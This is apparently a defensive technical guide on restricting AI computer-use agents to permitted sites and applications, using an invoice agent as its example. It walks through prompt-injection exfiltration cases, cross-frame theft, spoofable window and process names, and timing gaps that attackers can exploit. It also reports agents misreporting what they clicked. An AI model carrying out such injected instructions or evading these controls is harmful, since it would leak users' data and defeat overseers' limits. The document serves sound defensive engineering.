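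Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how seven browsers with AI agents handle content from different origins. In the least restrictive, a page whose prompt injection succeeded could use the agent to steal content from a frame, which the same-origin policy would normally prevent. A malicious frame could also use the agent against the page around it. The researchers demonstrated a complete attack on ChatGPT Atlas and found the preconditions for the attack in three other browsers. They ran the tests in January and February 2026, and the browsers may have changed since.

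To prevent this, the runtime can treat each frame as a separate site, hiding unlisted frames from the model and refusing clicks inside them. If the model works from screenshots, the runtime would have to blank out those frames in the image. If the company's scanned invoices came from scans.example.net in a frame, the agent would see an empty box instead of the invoices until somebody added that origin to the list.

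Pop-ups need a rule because a new window may show a different site from the page that opened it. The runtime can apply the same list to the new window, or refuse all pop-ups if the task does not need them.

Pages also make background requests to load images, fonts and scripts or to send data, and these never appear in the address bar. A network filter restricts these requests, but a list of pages that the agent may visit does not. The filter's list must therefore include the hosts that the accounting site depends on, or the site may stop working.

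Ready-made lists are a poor guide to which hosts are safe for an agent's browser. Glean's answer filter always keeps links to cdn.jsdelivr.net and unpkg.com, because removing them from generated code would break the code. That makes sense for a filter, but both hosts distribute software packages that anyone can publish, and Glean's reason does not show that an agent's browser should load scripts from them.

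With these decisions made, the website part of the invoice policy might look like this:

```
websites:
  https://invoices.example.com   read and act
  https://scans.example.net      read only, in a frame
  https://login.example.com      pass through, no agent actions
subdomains:            none
redirects:             check every address before requesting it
new windows:           refuse
background requests:   only to hosts on the network list
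```

### Reading and writing

The record above gives the agent different rights on different sites. A network proxy can partly enforce these differences by checking the HTTP method, the word in each web request that specifies the operation. For example, GET requests a page or file, and POST submits data.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes both kinds of restriction for the cloud version of Codex. OpenAI turns off the agent's internet access by default. Customers who turn it on can start with an empty list, use a preset list of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need, or allow all domains. They can also restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which blocks POST, PUT, PATCH, DELETE and other methods. HEAD requests information about a page without its content, and OPTIONS asks which methods the server accepts.

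OpenAI illustrates the danger with a bug report that contains hidden instructions. Codex follows them and sends the description of the latest code change to an outside server in a POST request. A domain list that omits that server would block the request, and the restriction on methods would block it even if the server were listed. Neither setting applies to the customer's setup scripts, which run with full internet access before the agent starts.

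Restricting HTTP methods is less effective against leaks than against unwanted changes. A GET request can carry private data in its address, like the account number sent to verify.example.net. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses requested from them. Some badly designed servers also delete or change data in response to GET, although the HTTP standard defines GET as a method for reading.

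The proxy must also be able to read the method, which encryption can hide. The local version of Codex has a "limited" network mode that permits only the three reading methods, and this restriction fails closed. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the mode disables SOCKS5, a general way to relay traffic, because the proxy cannot inspect the encrypted contents to see whether an operation only reads.

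The invoice agent could not work with reading methods alone, since saving an invoice normally requires a POST request. The company needs rules that differ by site. Coder, which makes a firewall for AI agents, supports rules that combine methods, domains and paths:

```
method=GET,POST  domain=invoices.example.com
method=GET       domain=scans.example.net  path=/invoices/*
```

In this format, a rule that omits a part allows every value for that part. The first rule allows every path on the accounting site. Without `method=GET,POST`, it would also allow every method, including DELETE.

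### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Unlike the invoice company, a person who asks a browser agent to plan a meal and order the ingredients may not know in advance which sites the agent will need. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, a system Google designed for such tasks. The agent works in a browser where the user is logged in to many sites, and Parker, of Chrome's security team, is concerned that an attacker who took control of the agent could move data between sites that Chrome normally keeps apart.

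In the full design, Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. In the meal example, a recipe site could be read-only and the grocer's site read-writable, while the user's bank would be in neither set. Chrome would not send the model the content of any frame whose origin is outside both sets.

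This limits where stolen data can come from and where it can go. A hijacked agent could copy text from the recipe site to the grocer's site, but it could not read the bank's site or type into an attacker's form. It could still misuse the grocer's site, for example by ordering the wrong things.

The planner, the model that chooses the agent's next action, can propose a new origin but cannot add one. A gating function first decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. For navigation, Google uses a variant of its User Alignment Critic, a separate model that approves or vetoes the planner's actions. When the planner proposes opening a page on a new origin, Chrome runs this check before adding the origin and loading the page. Chrome runs the same check when a page itself initiates navigation to a new origin.

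Google keeps untrusted web content away from the gating function. The critic receives only metadata about a proposed action, so instructions on a web page cannot reach it directly. The planner can read such instructions and use pages the user has shared with it, but it needs the gating function's approval to add an origin.

Chrome also has a fixed rule that permits addresses the model writes itself only if they are known and public, because such addresses could contain private information. For tools outside the web, Google separates calls that read from calls that write and checks whether each call suits the task.

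Keeping web content away from the gating function is an improvement over relying on the planner to restrict its own access, but an attacker may still influence what the gating function receives. For example, an injected line could cause the planner to propose invoice-verification.example.net, a name the attacker chose to sound relevant to invoices. The gating function may well refuse that origin, but its decision depends on a model's judgement, whereas the company's fixed list would refuse it every time.

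The full design may not yet be in use. In December 2025, Parker reported that Google had first implemented a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a Google post from August 4, Berschadski (2026) says the company is extending Chrome's protections by limiting agents to origins relevant to the task. Berschadski does not mention either set, so the post does not confirm that the read-only one is in use.

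That gap matters because the read-only set would keep unrelated frames from the model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the preconditions for an attack in three browsers, including Chrome with Gemini, without demonstrating a complete one. Their finding is consistent with Chrome not yet restricting reading, although they tested it about six months before Berschadski's post.

### Fixed lists and lists that grow

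A fixed list can be reviewed and tested before the agent reads any untrusted text, and nothing that happens during the run can add to it. But whoever writes the list has to know which domains the task needs. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains for Codex may take trial and error, and offers its preset list to make this easier. The preset includes github.com and google.com, so it carries the same risk as GitLab's recommended domains.

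Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that a user may want an agent to combine information from several websites or open tabs, and that the agent may need access to everything the user can see to be as capable as possible. A fixed list of allowed sites would either make such an agent much less useful or become so long that it offered little protection.

The simplest way to extend a list is to ask the user. In Claude in Chrome, users can set a site to "always allow", then review or revoke that permission in the extension's settings. An organisation's own lists still apply, whatever the user has approved. The weakness is that a permission granted for one task remains for later ones. Chrome's sets, by contrast, apply only to a single session.

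During an unattended run, no person is available to approve requests. Codex can send some of them, including blocked network requests, to a second AI agent for review. If the reviewer's session fails or Codex cannot interpret its answer, the request fails closed. The action also does not run if the review times out. These safeguards handle reviewer failures properly, but they do not stop the reviewer from approving the wrong site.

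Another approach, OpenAI's Safe Url, checks whether the agent would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, OpenAI either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way. This could let an agent read unfamiliar pages without a long allowlist, but it depends on recognising private information in the request, whereas an allowlist only has to recognise the destination.

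A fixed list is clearly better for the invoice agent because the task is the same every day, it runs without supervision, and a request for a new site is more likely to indicate a mistake or an attack than a real need. For open-ended research, a reasonable compromise is to let the list of sites the agent can read grow but keep the list of sites it can write to fixed. The agent should then have as little private information as possible, since even a read request can leak some of it.

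Many tasks that seem to need a list that grows during a run can use one that changes only between runs. Berschadski suggests that a browser agent could log in to several billing platforms to retrieve and reconcile invoices. The company knows which suppliers it pays, so the runtime could build each day's list from the company's approved supplier records before the agent starts. The runtime would add a new supplier's site only after an employee approved the supplier, and a link in an invoice could not add it.

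## How can an agent be confined to named applications?

The invoice agent's record allows one application, Microsoft Edge. An application has no web address to compare with a list, so the runtime has to recognise Edge by other features, some of which are easy to fake.

### What identifies an application

On Windows, the runtime could look at five features of a running program, or process:

| Feature | Value for Edge | Can another program imitate it? |
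|---|---|---|
| Window title | New invoice - Microsoft Edge | Yes, at any moment |
| Product name | Microsoft Edge | Yes, unless a signature covers it |
| Process name | msedge | Yes, by renaming a file |
| File path | `C:\Program Files (x86)\Microsoft\Edge\Application\msedge.exe` | Only with permission to write to that folder |
| Developer's signature | Microsoft Corporation | Not without the developer's secret key |

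The window title is the weakest way to identify an application, because a web page supplies part of it. A page open in Chrome could have the title "New invoice - Microsoft Edge", and a runtime that searched titles for "Microsoft Edge" would accept the Chrome window. The product name is text in the program file, and any developer can write "Microsoft Edge" there.

Windows itself records which file a process came from, so the path is better evidence, but how far it can be trusted depends on who can write to the folder. An ordinary Windows account cannot write to `Program Files` but can write to its own downloads folder, so a rule that allows programs in the downloads folder lets the agent run any program it downloads there.

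A developer signs a program by using a secret key to compute a code from the file's contents. Windows can verify the code with a public certificate, and the verification fails if the file has changed since it was signed. A valid signature identifies the file's publisher, but a rule that accepts everything signed by Microsoft would also accept PowerShell, which can run almost any command. The rule should require both the signature and the product name, because an impostor who copies the name still cannot sign the file as Microsoft.

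Phones identify applications more reliably than desktop systems do. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), a paper on attacks between apps inside ChatGPT, compares the two. Android gives each app its own user ID, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses that ID to identify the sender of each message between apps. On iOS, apps that share data need entitlements that the system verifies. Desktop systems separate the memory of different processes and control access to the channels between them. But programs that a person starts on Windows normally all run under that person's account, so the account does not distinguish Edge from a newly downloaded program.

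Copilot Studio's access control uses weak identifiers for applications. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* tells developers to enter an application's product name or process name, which they can look up in Windows Task Manager. Its examples, "Microsoft Edge", "msedge" and "Notepad", include no path or signature. If Copilot Studio compares only these names, a downloaded program called `msedge.exe` would pass the check.

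A malicious program that is already running may not need the agent's clicks, but it could still exploit what the agent types. Copilot Studio can also store a password for a desktop application, which the developer again identifies by name. A malicious program with the same name might receive the password if it displayed a sign-in box. Microsoft does not explain how it matches the names, so a company that relies on them should test with a harmless renamed program.

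### Application approvals in Claude

Anthropic asks the user to approve applications during the session. According to Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026), a summary of changes to Claude Code, computer use came to the desktop app in late March 2026 and to the command-line version a week later. Computer use is off by default in both.

The first time Claude needs an application, the user sees a request and can allow or deny it. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the manual for the command-line version, explains that the request lists extra permissions, such as clipboard access, and the number of other applications that Claude Code will hide. Approval normally lasts until the session ends, but it expires after 30 minutes in sessions started through Dispatch, which lets users send Claude tasks from a phone.

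Claude Code then hides the other applications so that Claude interacts only with approved ones. It leaves its own terminal window visible to the user but removes it from screenshots, so text in that window does not reach the model as if it were part of the task. Hiding applications also makes accidental clicks in the wrong window less likely. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for the desktop app, states that no sandbox separates Claude from the user's applications, so hiding them is not a complete barrier. The page also describes a different default for macOS 15 or later, in which Claude works in background windows while the user works in others.

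Some applications give much wider access than their names suggest. Anthropic adds a warning to requests for these:

- Terminals and code editors are "equivalent to shell access". A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, and many code editors contain one.
- Finder, the file manager on a Mac, can read or write any file. Claude also needs approval for Finder before it can click the desktop or the Dock.
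- System Settings can change the computer's settings.

The user can still approve all of them. But approval does not always bring full control, because Anthropic fixes a level for each category of application, and users cannot change it. Its desktop documentation gives these levels:

| Level | What Claude can do | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Look at the application without operating it | Trading platforms and browsers |
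| Click only | Click and scroll with the mouse, without any keyboard input | Code editors and terminals |
| Full control | Use the mouse and keyboard freely, including to drag items | All other applications |

Anthropic explains that the levels steer Claude towards more precise tools. Claude should use Claude in Chrome for browser work and its own command tool, Bash, for commands. This also helps security, because both tools can have their own restrictions. For example, Claude in Chrome can enforce an organisation's site lists, which typing into an ordinary browser window would bypass. OpenAI explicitly gives a security reason for Codex, which cannot operate terminal applications or Codex itself because doing so could bypass its security policies.

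Anthropic names no dedicated tool for trading platforms, so steering does not explain the limit on them. The cost of a mistaken trade is a more likely reason. Anthropic's pages are also inconsistent about these applications. The desktop documentation lists them as view-only, while the Cowork help page lists investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications as blocked by default. If they are view-only, account balances can still appear in screenshots, which the user can prevent by closing the application.

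The lower levels still leave some risk. A web page that Claude can only view may contain a prompt injection, and one click on a code editor's "Run" button can start a program. The last row of the table is more worrying because, taken literally, it gives Claude full control of any approved application that Anthropic has not put in a stricter category, which could include an unfamiliar browser. Giving unfamiliar applications view-only access at first would be safer.

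These approvals work better for a person at the computer than for the invoice company. The command-line version requires an interactive session, so it could not run unattended overnight. Even with someone present, Claude could read the accounting site in an ordinary Edge window but could not fill in the form. Codex offers an "Always allow" choice that carries an approval into future tasks. This is more convenient for repeated work, but an application approved for one harmless task remains available for later tasks that may not be harmless.

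### Why the application list needs other limits

Even if the runtime identifies Edge perfectly, it has learned little about what the agent is doing. Every website opens in the same program. So do some of the computer's own files and Edge's settings:

| What Edge displays | Application list alone | Application list and website list |
|---|---|---|
| `https://invoices.example.com/new` | Permit | Permit |
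| The supplier's shop | Permit | Refuse |
| `file:///C:/Payroll/salaries.pdf` | Permit | Refuse |
| `edge://settings` | Permit | Refuse |

The website check refuses the payroll file because its address has no host, and it refuses the settings page because `settings` is not a listed host. The runtime can tie the two lists together by requiring every application to have a second check:

```
ALLOWED_APPS = {"Microsoft Edge": permitted}   # the website check

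def may_act(process, address):
    app = verified_name(process)    # None if the signature is invalid
    if app not in ALLOWED_APPS:
        return False
    return ALLOWED_APPS[app](address)
```

A programmer who adds Chrome to this list has to enter a value after its name. If that value contains no usable check, the last line causes an error, which the runtime should treat as a refusal. A separate list of browsers would be easier to get wrong, because a browser missing from it would be treated as an ordinary application.

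Terminals and file managers are harder to limit in this way. If a terminal is permitted, the runtime would detect only keystrokes, even when they start another program or an upload. It could try to inspect each command, but the same command can be written in many ways. In a file manager, the agent can delete a folder or double-click a file to start a program. The invoice agent doesn't need a terminal or a file manager, so its list should omit them.

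### Application control in the operating system

A runtime check usually takes effect after a program has opened, when it refuses the agent's clicks inside the new window, and by then the program may have done damage. For example, if a fake invoice links to a program and the agent downloads and opens that program from Edge, it can start copying files without any further action from the agent.

Application control in the operating system acts earlier. Before Windows starts a program, it checks the file against the company's rules, which can identify files by signature, path or exact contents. If no rule allows the file, none of its code runs, whether the agent, the user or another program tried to start it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) includes Windows application control policies among the tools for isolating agents.

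The operating system's list has to cover everything the machine needs, but the runtime's list can be different for each run. If the company wrote its runtime in Python, Windows would have to let Python run. Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions from other files, so allowing it may also allow scripts that nobody has reviewed. The runtime therefore still has to keep the agent from starting Python.

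Commercial products add limits on what an approved program can do. In *Applying ThreatLocker to agentic AI tools*, Pomaranski describes her own company's products, so the article is better evidence of how they work than of how effective they are. ThreatLocker controls which programs can start, including those an agent starts. Its Ringfencing feature limits the files, applications and internet addresses an approved program can reach. ThreatLocker's published policy for Claude Code allows Git, Python and several other programming tools.

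Customers have to add some rules to that policy themselves. Programming agents often start small tools stored inside a project, and the paths to these tools differ between users and projects. Pomaranski explains that a shared policy listing these paths would be either too narrow to be useful or too permissive to be safe. She advises customers to begin in "Monitor Only" mode, in which ThreatLocker records the programs it would have blocked, and to add any missing rules before switching to enforcement. Until a customer makes that switch, unlisted programs are logged but still run.

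A machine for processing invoices needs far fewer programs than a programmer's laptop. Microsoft recommends using dedicated machines for computer use and removing unnecessary software from them. Anthropic suggests a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) or a container with minimal privileges. Either setup makes a short list of allowed applications realistic, and the agent cannot open a payroll application that isn't installed.

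### Windows that are hard to name

Some windows do not fit neatly under any application on the list.

While the agent is working in Edge, Windows may show a system dialog requesting an administrator's approval. Approving the request could change the controls that confine the agent. OpenAI prevents Codex from signing in as an administrator or approving security and privacy requests. The invoice runtime can refuse to act in any system dialog, since entering an invoice should not require one.

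**File pickers.** When a website asks for a file, the browser opens a file picker, a box for choosing one. On Windows the picker usually belongs to the browser's own process, so a check that allows the browser also allows the picker. The agent could use it to attach a payroll file to an invoice, and the Windows version also lets users rename and delete files. The runtime can refuse all file pickers. If a task requires an upload, the runtime can supply a file chosen in advance, and the agent's Windows account should have access only to the folders it needs.

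A remote desktop application shows another computer's screen in a window. The local operating system can identify the remote desktop application, but it cannot verify which program is open on the other computer. The runtime would have to guess from the picture, where a window title is easy to fake. If the work has to happen remotely, the company should put the runtime and its checks on the remote computer. Otherwise, it should leave the remote desktop application off the list of allowed applications.

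**Applications that open others.** A link in one application may open another, as when a link on a web page opens an email program or a spreadsheet. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude could open Chrome without approval by clicking a link in an approved email application. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. Users of the desktop app can also keep a list of denied applications, but Anthropic warns that Claude may still affect these indirectly through an allowed one. Application control would stop Chrome from starting if Chrome were not on the allowed list. But if the machine needed Chrome for something else, Chrome would have to be on the list, and Windows would let it start no matter what had opened it.

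For the invoice agent, the application part of the policy could therefore be:

```
applications:
  Microsoft Edge
    signature:          Microsoft Corporation, valid
    path:               C:\Program Files (x86)\Microsoft\Edge\Application\msedge.exe
    second check:       website list
    file pickers:       refuse
    links to other applications:  refuse
system dialogs:         refuse
all other applications: refuse
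```

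## How does the runtime know which site and application the agent is about to act on?

When the invoice agent asks to click at coordinates (412, 300), the runtime can use several sources to identify what is there. A web page controls some of them, and all of them can be out of date by the time the click happens.

### Sources of evidence

The table ranks five sources from strongest to weakest:

| Source | What it can establish | How it can be wrong |
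|---|---|---|
| The browser's report of the address | The website in a particular tab | It may describe a different tab or frame from the one that receives the click |
| The operating system's report of the window and its process | The application | It cannot tell one website from another, and the front window may not receive the click |
| The accessibility tree | The button or field at a point | It has gaps, and the page writes the labels |
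| Text read from a screenshot | What was visible at one moment | The page can draw any text it likes |
| The model's own statement | What the model takes itself to be doing | The model relies on the screenshot and on text from the page |

The browser records the address of every open page, and a page cannot make the browser record another site's address in place of its own. A runtime that controls the browser through an automation interface can read these addresses directly. *Browser use tool*, Anthropic's developer manual for using Claude in a browser, has the runtime pass on each tab's identifier, title and address and mark the active tab. The page chooses its own title, so only the address is useful for checking the destination.

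That list of tabs is meant for the model, and it can be out of date. When an action fails, the runtime returns an error without a list, so a tab that opened during the failed action appears only with the next successful result. Anthropic also tells developers to report the address where a new tab opened, even if it later redirects. The runtime should therefore query the browser for each check instead of reusing the last list it prepared for the model.

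The tab's address is also not precise enough if the click lands in a frame. Anthropic leaves the developer's program to work out which frame contains a given point. The runtime then needs that frame's origin as well as the outer page's.

An impostor browser could report any address, so the runtime needs the operating system to confirm that the window belongs to the real Edge. Checking which window is in front is not quite enough, because a click normally goes to the topmost window at that point, while keystrokes go to the window with the keyboard focus. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces misdirected actions on Android phones to a similar problem. Android delivers a tap to whatever occupies the coordinates, and the agents studied did not verify which app received it.

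Lists of open windows can be incomplete. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) found that the window list on an Ubuntu desktop omitted notifications that the desktop itself drew. Checking the list for new windows also missed a window that already existed but had been hidden. Before the agent clicks at screen coordinates (412, 300), for example, the runtime should look up which window is at that point and refuse the click if it can't identify one.

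The accessibility tree is a structured description of the screen that the system provides for screen readers and other assistive software. It can show that the point lies inside a button labelled "Save". But according to Anthropic, it often lacks useful entries for content that a page draws as an image, embedded remote desktops and frames from other origins. The page's author also writes most of the labels, so a label reading "invoices.example.com" does not show where the page came from.

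Screenshots are even weaker evidence of which site the agent is on. A page can draw a convincing address bar showing `https://invoices.example.com`, and software that reads the text perfectly will then report the wrong site. The model receives the same image, along with any instructions the page contains, so its statement that it is on the accounting site adds no independent evidence.

The model can be wrong about what it clicked even when the page contains no false text. In 45 of Xu's trials, another window covered an order button after the agent had taken its screenshot. Every click went to the other window, but the agent consistently reported clicking the order button because it was describing the screen in its screenshot.

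The runtime therefore cannot use screenshots or the model's statements as grounds to allow an action, but it can use them as additional grounds to refuse one. If the model's output describes filling in the supplier's order form while Edge reports invoices.example.com, the runtime has a good reason to stop. If the address is missing or unlisted, the runtime should always refuse, regardless of the model's output.

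### The gap between check and action

Even perfect evidence describes the past. This timeline shows one click of the invoice agent, with invented events and a gap of about the average length that Xu measured:

```
0.00 s   Edge shows https://invoices.example.com/new
         the runtime takes a screenshot
0.05 s   possible check: after the screenshot
0.10 s   the runtime sends the screenshot to the model
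3.00 s   the session expires, and Edge moves to
         https://login.example.com
6.35 s   the model answers: click at 412, 300
6.38 s   possible check: just before the click
6.51 s   Edge delivers the click to the page
         possible check: inside the browser
```

The model chooses to click the "Save" button, but the sign-in page replaces the form before the click arrives. The same point on the screen may now hold a link for changing the password. The policy lets the browser pass through login.example.com but does not let the agent act there. A runtime that checked the site only after the screenshot, and not again just before the click, would permit the click.

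Xu timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. The delay from screenshot to action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Qian and colleagues timed five Android agents, repeating three tasks ten times with each, and the average delays ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. Both samples are small, and faster models would shorten the delay, but the screen can still change while the model is working.

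Even without an attacker, a change on the screen often invalidates an action after the model has chosen it. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, called such actions stale. They ran two models three times each on 100 OSWorld tasks and estimated that 17.4% of steps were stale with the larger model and 17.2% with the smaller one.

Those figures probably overstate the danger for a destination check, because Su and colleagues estimated staleness from changes on the screen, and most such changes leave the agent on the same site. They also built a small model, NightWatch, that monitors the screen continuously and discards an action if its target seems to have gone. With NightWatch running, 8.3% of the larger model's steps were stale, and on OSWorld NightWatch discarded only 0.03 actions per task.

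Busy web pages are riskier. In 49 tasks on live dashboards, games and similar pages, the target had changed before 15.9% of targeted actions when the researchers switched discarding off, and before 3.6% when they left it on. An accounting form is probably more like the quiet desktop than like these pages.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether browser agents cope with such changes. They ran ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they built and five on live sites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance. In each case, something changed after the agent had looked at the page: a pop-up covered a link, a price rose past the user's limit, or a one-time password expired. Every agent failed some cases, and seven failed all 14.

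The other three agents avoided the failures caused by pop-ups and moving content because they selected an element in the page's structure instead of a point on the screen. If the element disappeared, the click usually failed rather than landing on something else. These agents still acted on outdated prices and expired passwords. In a separate test with one agent, warning it in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, since it was still acting on an old observation.

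### Three moments for the check

Suppose the session expires either at 3 seconds, as in the timeline, or at 6.45 seconds, just after the last moment at which the runtime can check:

| When the check happens | Time left unchecked | Session expires at 3 s | Session expires at 6.45 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the screenshot | About 6.5 s | Click lands on the sign-in page | Click lands on the sign-in page |
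| Just before the click | About 0.13 s | Refuse | Click lands on the sign-in page |
| Inside the browser, as it delivers the click | None | Refuse | Refuse |

The 0.13 seconds comes from a safeguard that Jiang and colleagues built. It records changes to the page's structure and layout while the model is working, then cancels the action if it finds any. The researchers ran each of the 14 cases ten times, and the safeguard prevented every failure while adding less than 0.05 seconds to each round.

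The remaining gap is short enough to make accidents rare. If each step of the invoice run takes 15 seconds and contains one click, a session that expires at a random moment has a 43% chance of expiring during a 6.5-second gap, but only about a 0.9% chance of expiring during a 0.13-second gap.

An attacker can try to time the change. In a simple model by Jiang and colleagues, the delay before the final check is equally likely to take any value within a range of *R* seconds. If the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds and *w* is shorter than *R*, one change has a probability of at most *w*/*R* of hitting it. For a gap of 0.13 seconds and a range of 5 seconds, that is 2.6%. When the researchers tried to hit the gap 2,000 times, they succeeded five times. The chance of success is low for one click, but it grows if the page can repeat the attempt on every visit.

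Only a check inside the browser closes the gap completely, but browsers offer no general way to make one. Jiang and colleagues propose that the runtime send each action with a condition, such as the identity of the target element, and that the browser carry out the action only if the condition still holds. For the invoice agent, the condition could be that the page receiving the click has the origin `https://invoices.example.com`.

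Two existing measures come close. In Anthropic's browser tool, Claude can refer to an element by a label such as `ref_3`, which stops being valid when the tab moves to another page. A runtime that keeps these labels up to date will reject the click, but if it first turns the label into screen coordinates, a page change just before the click may still go undetected. The second measure, the Edge policy, prevents unlisted pages from loading at all. The supplier's shop then cannot replace the form while the model is working, and the timing matters only for moves between permitted hosts, such as the one to the sign-in page.

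### What the last check should compare

Just before each click, Xu's program took a second screenshot and compared its pixels with the first, both around the target and elsewhere on the screen. It also checked for new windows. These checks took less than 0.1 seconds and caught the change in all 180 trials involving windows and notifications, with no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. They missed almost every page change that left no visible trace.

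Comparing pixels can also stop useful work on busier pages. Su and colleagues rebuilt the method and tested it on their 49 web tasks, where the larger model succeeded 33.3% of the time with it and 39.5% without it. They attribute the drop to harmless refreshes, which a pixel check cannot distinguish from changes that matter. Success rates varied by about four percentage points between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their monitor, which can cancel an action because an advertisement has refreshed.

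A destination check can avoid most of this trouble by comparing only the process and the origin. A refreshed advertisement does not change the address of the page around it, so the runtime can still permit a click on the form. The check will not detect a "Save" button that has moved or an amount that has changed. These risks concern what the agent does on a permitted site, and a company that wants to catch them needs a separate check with its own acceptable rate of false alarms.

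### Checks within a batch

The gap grows when the model returns several actions at once, because it chose all of them from the same view of the screen. In its instructions for computer use, Anthropic tells developers to stop a batch at the first failure. Later actions usually depend on earlier ones. For example, typed text goes into whatever the preceding click selected.

Anthropic's advice to seek human confirmation before each action in a batch applies equally to destination checks, although Anthropic does not say so here.

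Suppose the supplier's name on the invoice form is a link to its shop, just above the amount box. The agent returns three actions: click the box, type "1250" and press Enter. The click lands slightly too high and opens the shop, where the cursor starts in a quantity box.

| Action | Page that receives it | One check per batch | A check before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click at 412, 300 | invoices.example.com | Permit | Permit |
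| Type "1250" | shop.example.net | Types 1250 as the quantity | Refuse |
| Press Enter | shop.example.net | Orders 1,250 items | Skip |

Stopping at the first failure would not help a runtime that checks once per batch, because the click succeeded in opening a link. The runtime has to treat the refused destination as a failure. It can then follow Anthropic's existing procedure by returning an error for the refused action, marking the later ones as not executed, and letting Claude plan again if the policy allows the run to continue.

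The check before the agent types "1250" can still fail because of timing. After the click, a browser may keep showing the old page for a moment, until the new one starts to arrive. If the runtime reads the address then, it will find invoices.example.com and permit the typing. It therefore has to wait for any page load to finish before it reads the address. A still screen is a poor sign that loading has finished, since a page may pause halfway, as Su and colleagues point out. The browser's loading status is more direct evidence.

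The runtime should check the address again after the last action in a batch, before it returns a screenshot or text, because no later action will prompt another check. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude clicks a search box, types a query and presses Enter, which loads a page of results. If that page were on an unlisted site, then without the final check the runtime could send its contents to the model, including any injected instructions.

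Anthropic offers a setting that limits Claude to one action per answer, but the runtime would still need to check each action because there would be a gap before it while the model was working. The setting also requires more rounds. At 15 seconds and 5 cents a step, the three actions above would take 45 seconds and cost 15 cents, instead of 15 seconds and 5 cents. Checking every action in the runtime takes much less time and money.

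Some batches should still end early. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), which describes a combined interface for desktop agents, instructs the model to end a batch when a window or dialog opens, closes, moves or changes size, and when the agent switches windows or navigates. This is sensible, but it relies on the model to predict what a click will do, whereas the runtime can detect what changed after the click. The runtime can cancel the rest of a batch whenever the site or application changes, even if the new one is permitted, because the model chose the remaining actions for the previous screen.

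### Cua's driver policy

Cua makes a driver, a program that carries out an agent's actions on a desktop. How well its policy limits those actions depends heavily on what the driver checks. According to Cua's *Set permissions*, every request passes an authorisation check before it reaches the desktop, and the agent cannot change the settings through a request. If a developer specifies a policy file that is missing or invalid, the driver does not start.

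Cua provides a "bounded" mode for unattended agents. It requires a manifest, a file listing the permitted tools and the applications, files and web origins they may access. The manifest must also set an expiry time and a limit on idle time. The driver carries out permitted requests without asking anyone and denies the rest.

Developers can add a policy file that restricts the values passed to a tool, for example by allowing the command `browser_navigate` only with addresses on invoices.example.com. Cua warns that such a list cannot stop a page from redirecting after a click. The rule checks only the address in a navigation command, and a click doesn't include one. In the batch above, the agent reached the supplier's shop without issuing a navigation command.

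The list of origins in Cua's manifest is meant to cover more than navigation. The driver's general tools for clicking and typing act on whatever tab is open, so the driver refuses to start if a manifest contains both a list of origins and any of these tools. The agent has to use separate browser tools instead, such as `browser_click` and `browser_type`.

This is a good way to handle a limit that the program could not enforce reliably. It has a drawback for a company whose agent needs both a browser and desktop applications, because Cua tells developers to run the two kinds of work in separate runtimes and keep the desktop one away from the browser. A second runtime without a manifest could type into any window, including the browser, and so bypass the first one's list. Cua also advises testing a manifest before unattended use. For the invoice agent, the test should include a permitted page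 that redirects to an unlisted one after a click.

### Before and after each action

The invoice runtime needs to check the receiving process, tab and frame before every action. After every action, it needs to wait for loading to finish and check where the agent has ended up, including any new tab or window. Using the `may_act` function from the application policy, the batch loop could be:

```
def run_batch(actions):
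    for action in actions:
        process, address = receiver(action)   # window, tab and frame
        if not may_act(process, address):
            return stop_batch(action)

        perform(action)
        wait_for_loading()                    # an error if time runs out

        for process, address in new_or_active_pages():
            if not may_act(process, address):
                return stop_batch(action)

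    return take_screenshot()
```

If `receiver` cannot identify the destination, it should raise an error, which ends the function before the action happens. The same applies if loading never finishes. The program that called `run_batch` must not run the remaining actions after an error. The loop takes a screenshot only after the last check succeeds, so a page on an unlisted site does not reach the model.

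Jiang and colleagues discuss another kind of check after an action, in which a language model judges whether the result matches what the agent intended. This might catch an amount entered in the wrong box on the right site, which a list of allowed sites cannot. But the judgement may differ between runs, and each one requires another model call. This check is better suited to finding mistakes than to deciding where the agent may act.

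A check that runs after the action also cannot undo it. If pressing Enter sends an order to another site, only a control that acts before the request leaves the machine, such as the Edge policy or the network filter, can stop the order.

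## What should happen when the site or application cannot be confirmed?

When the invoice runtime cannot identify the page or window that would receive a click, the batch loop stops with an error without clicking. The program that called the loop must then handle the rest of the run. Ending the run keeps the agent off other sites but is often unnecessary, because many of these failures disappear within a second or two.

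### Three verdicts

The checks so far have returned only True or False. To choose a sensible next move, the runtime needs a third result:

| Verdict | What the runtime knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | The destination is on the list | The invoice form |
| Not allowed | The destination is not on the list | The supplier's shop |
| Unconfirmed | Neither | A frozen Edge window |

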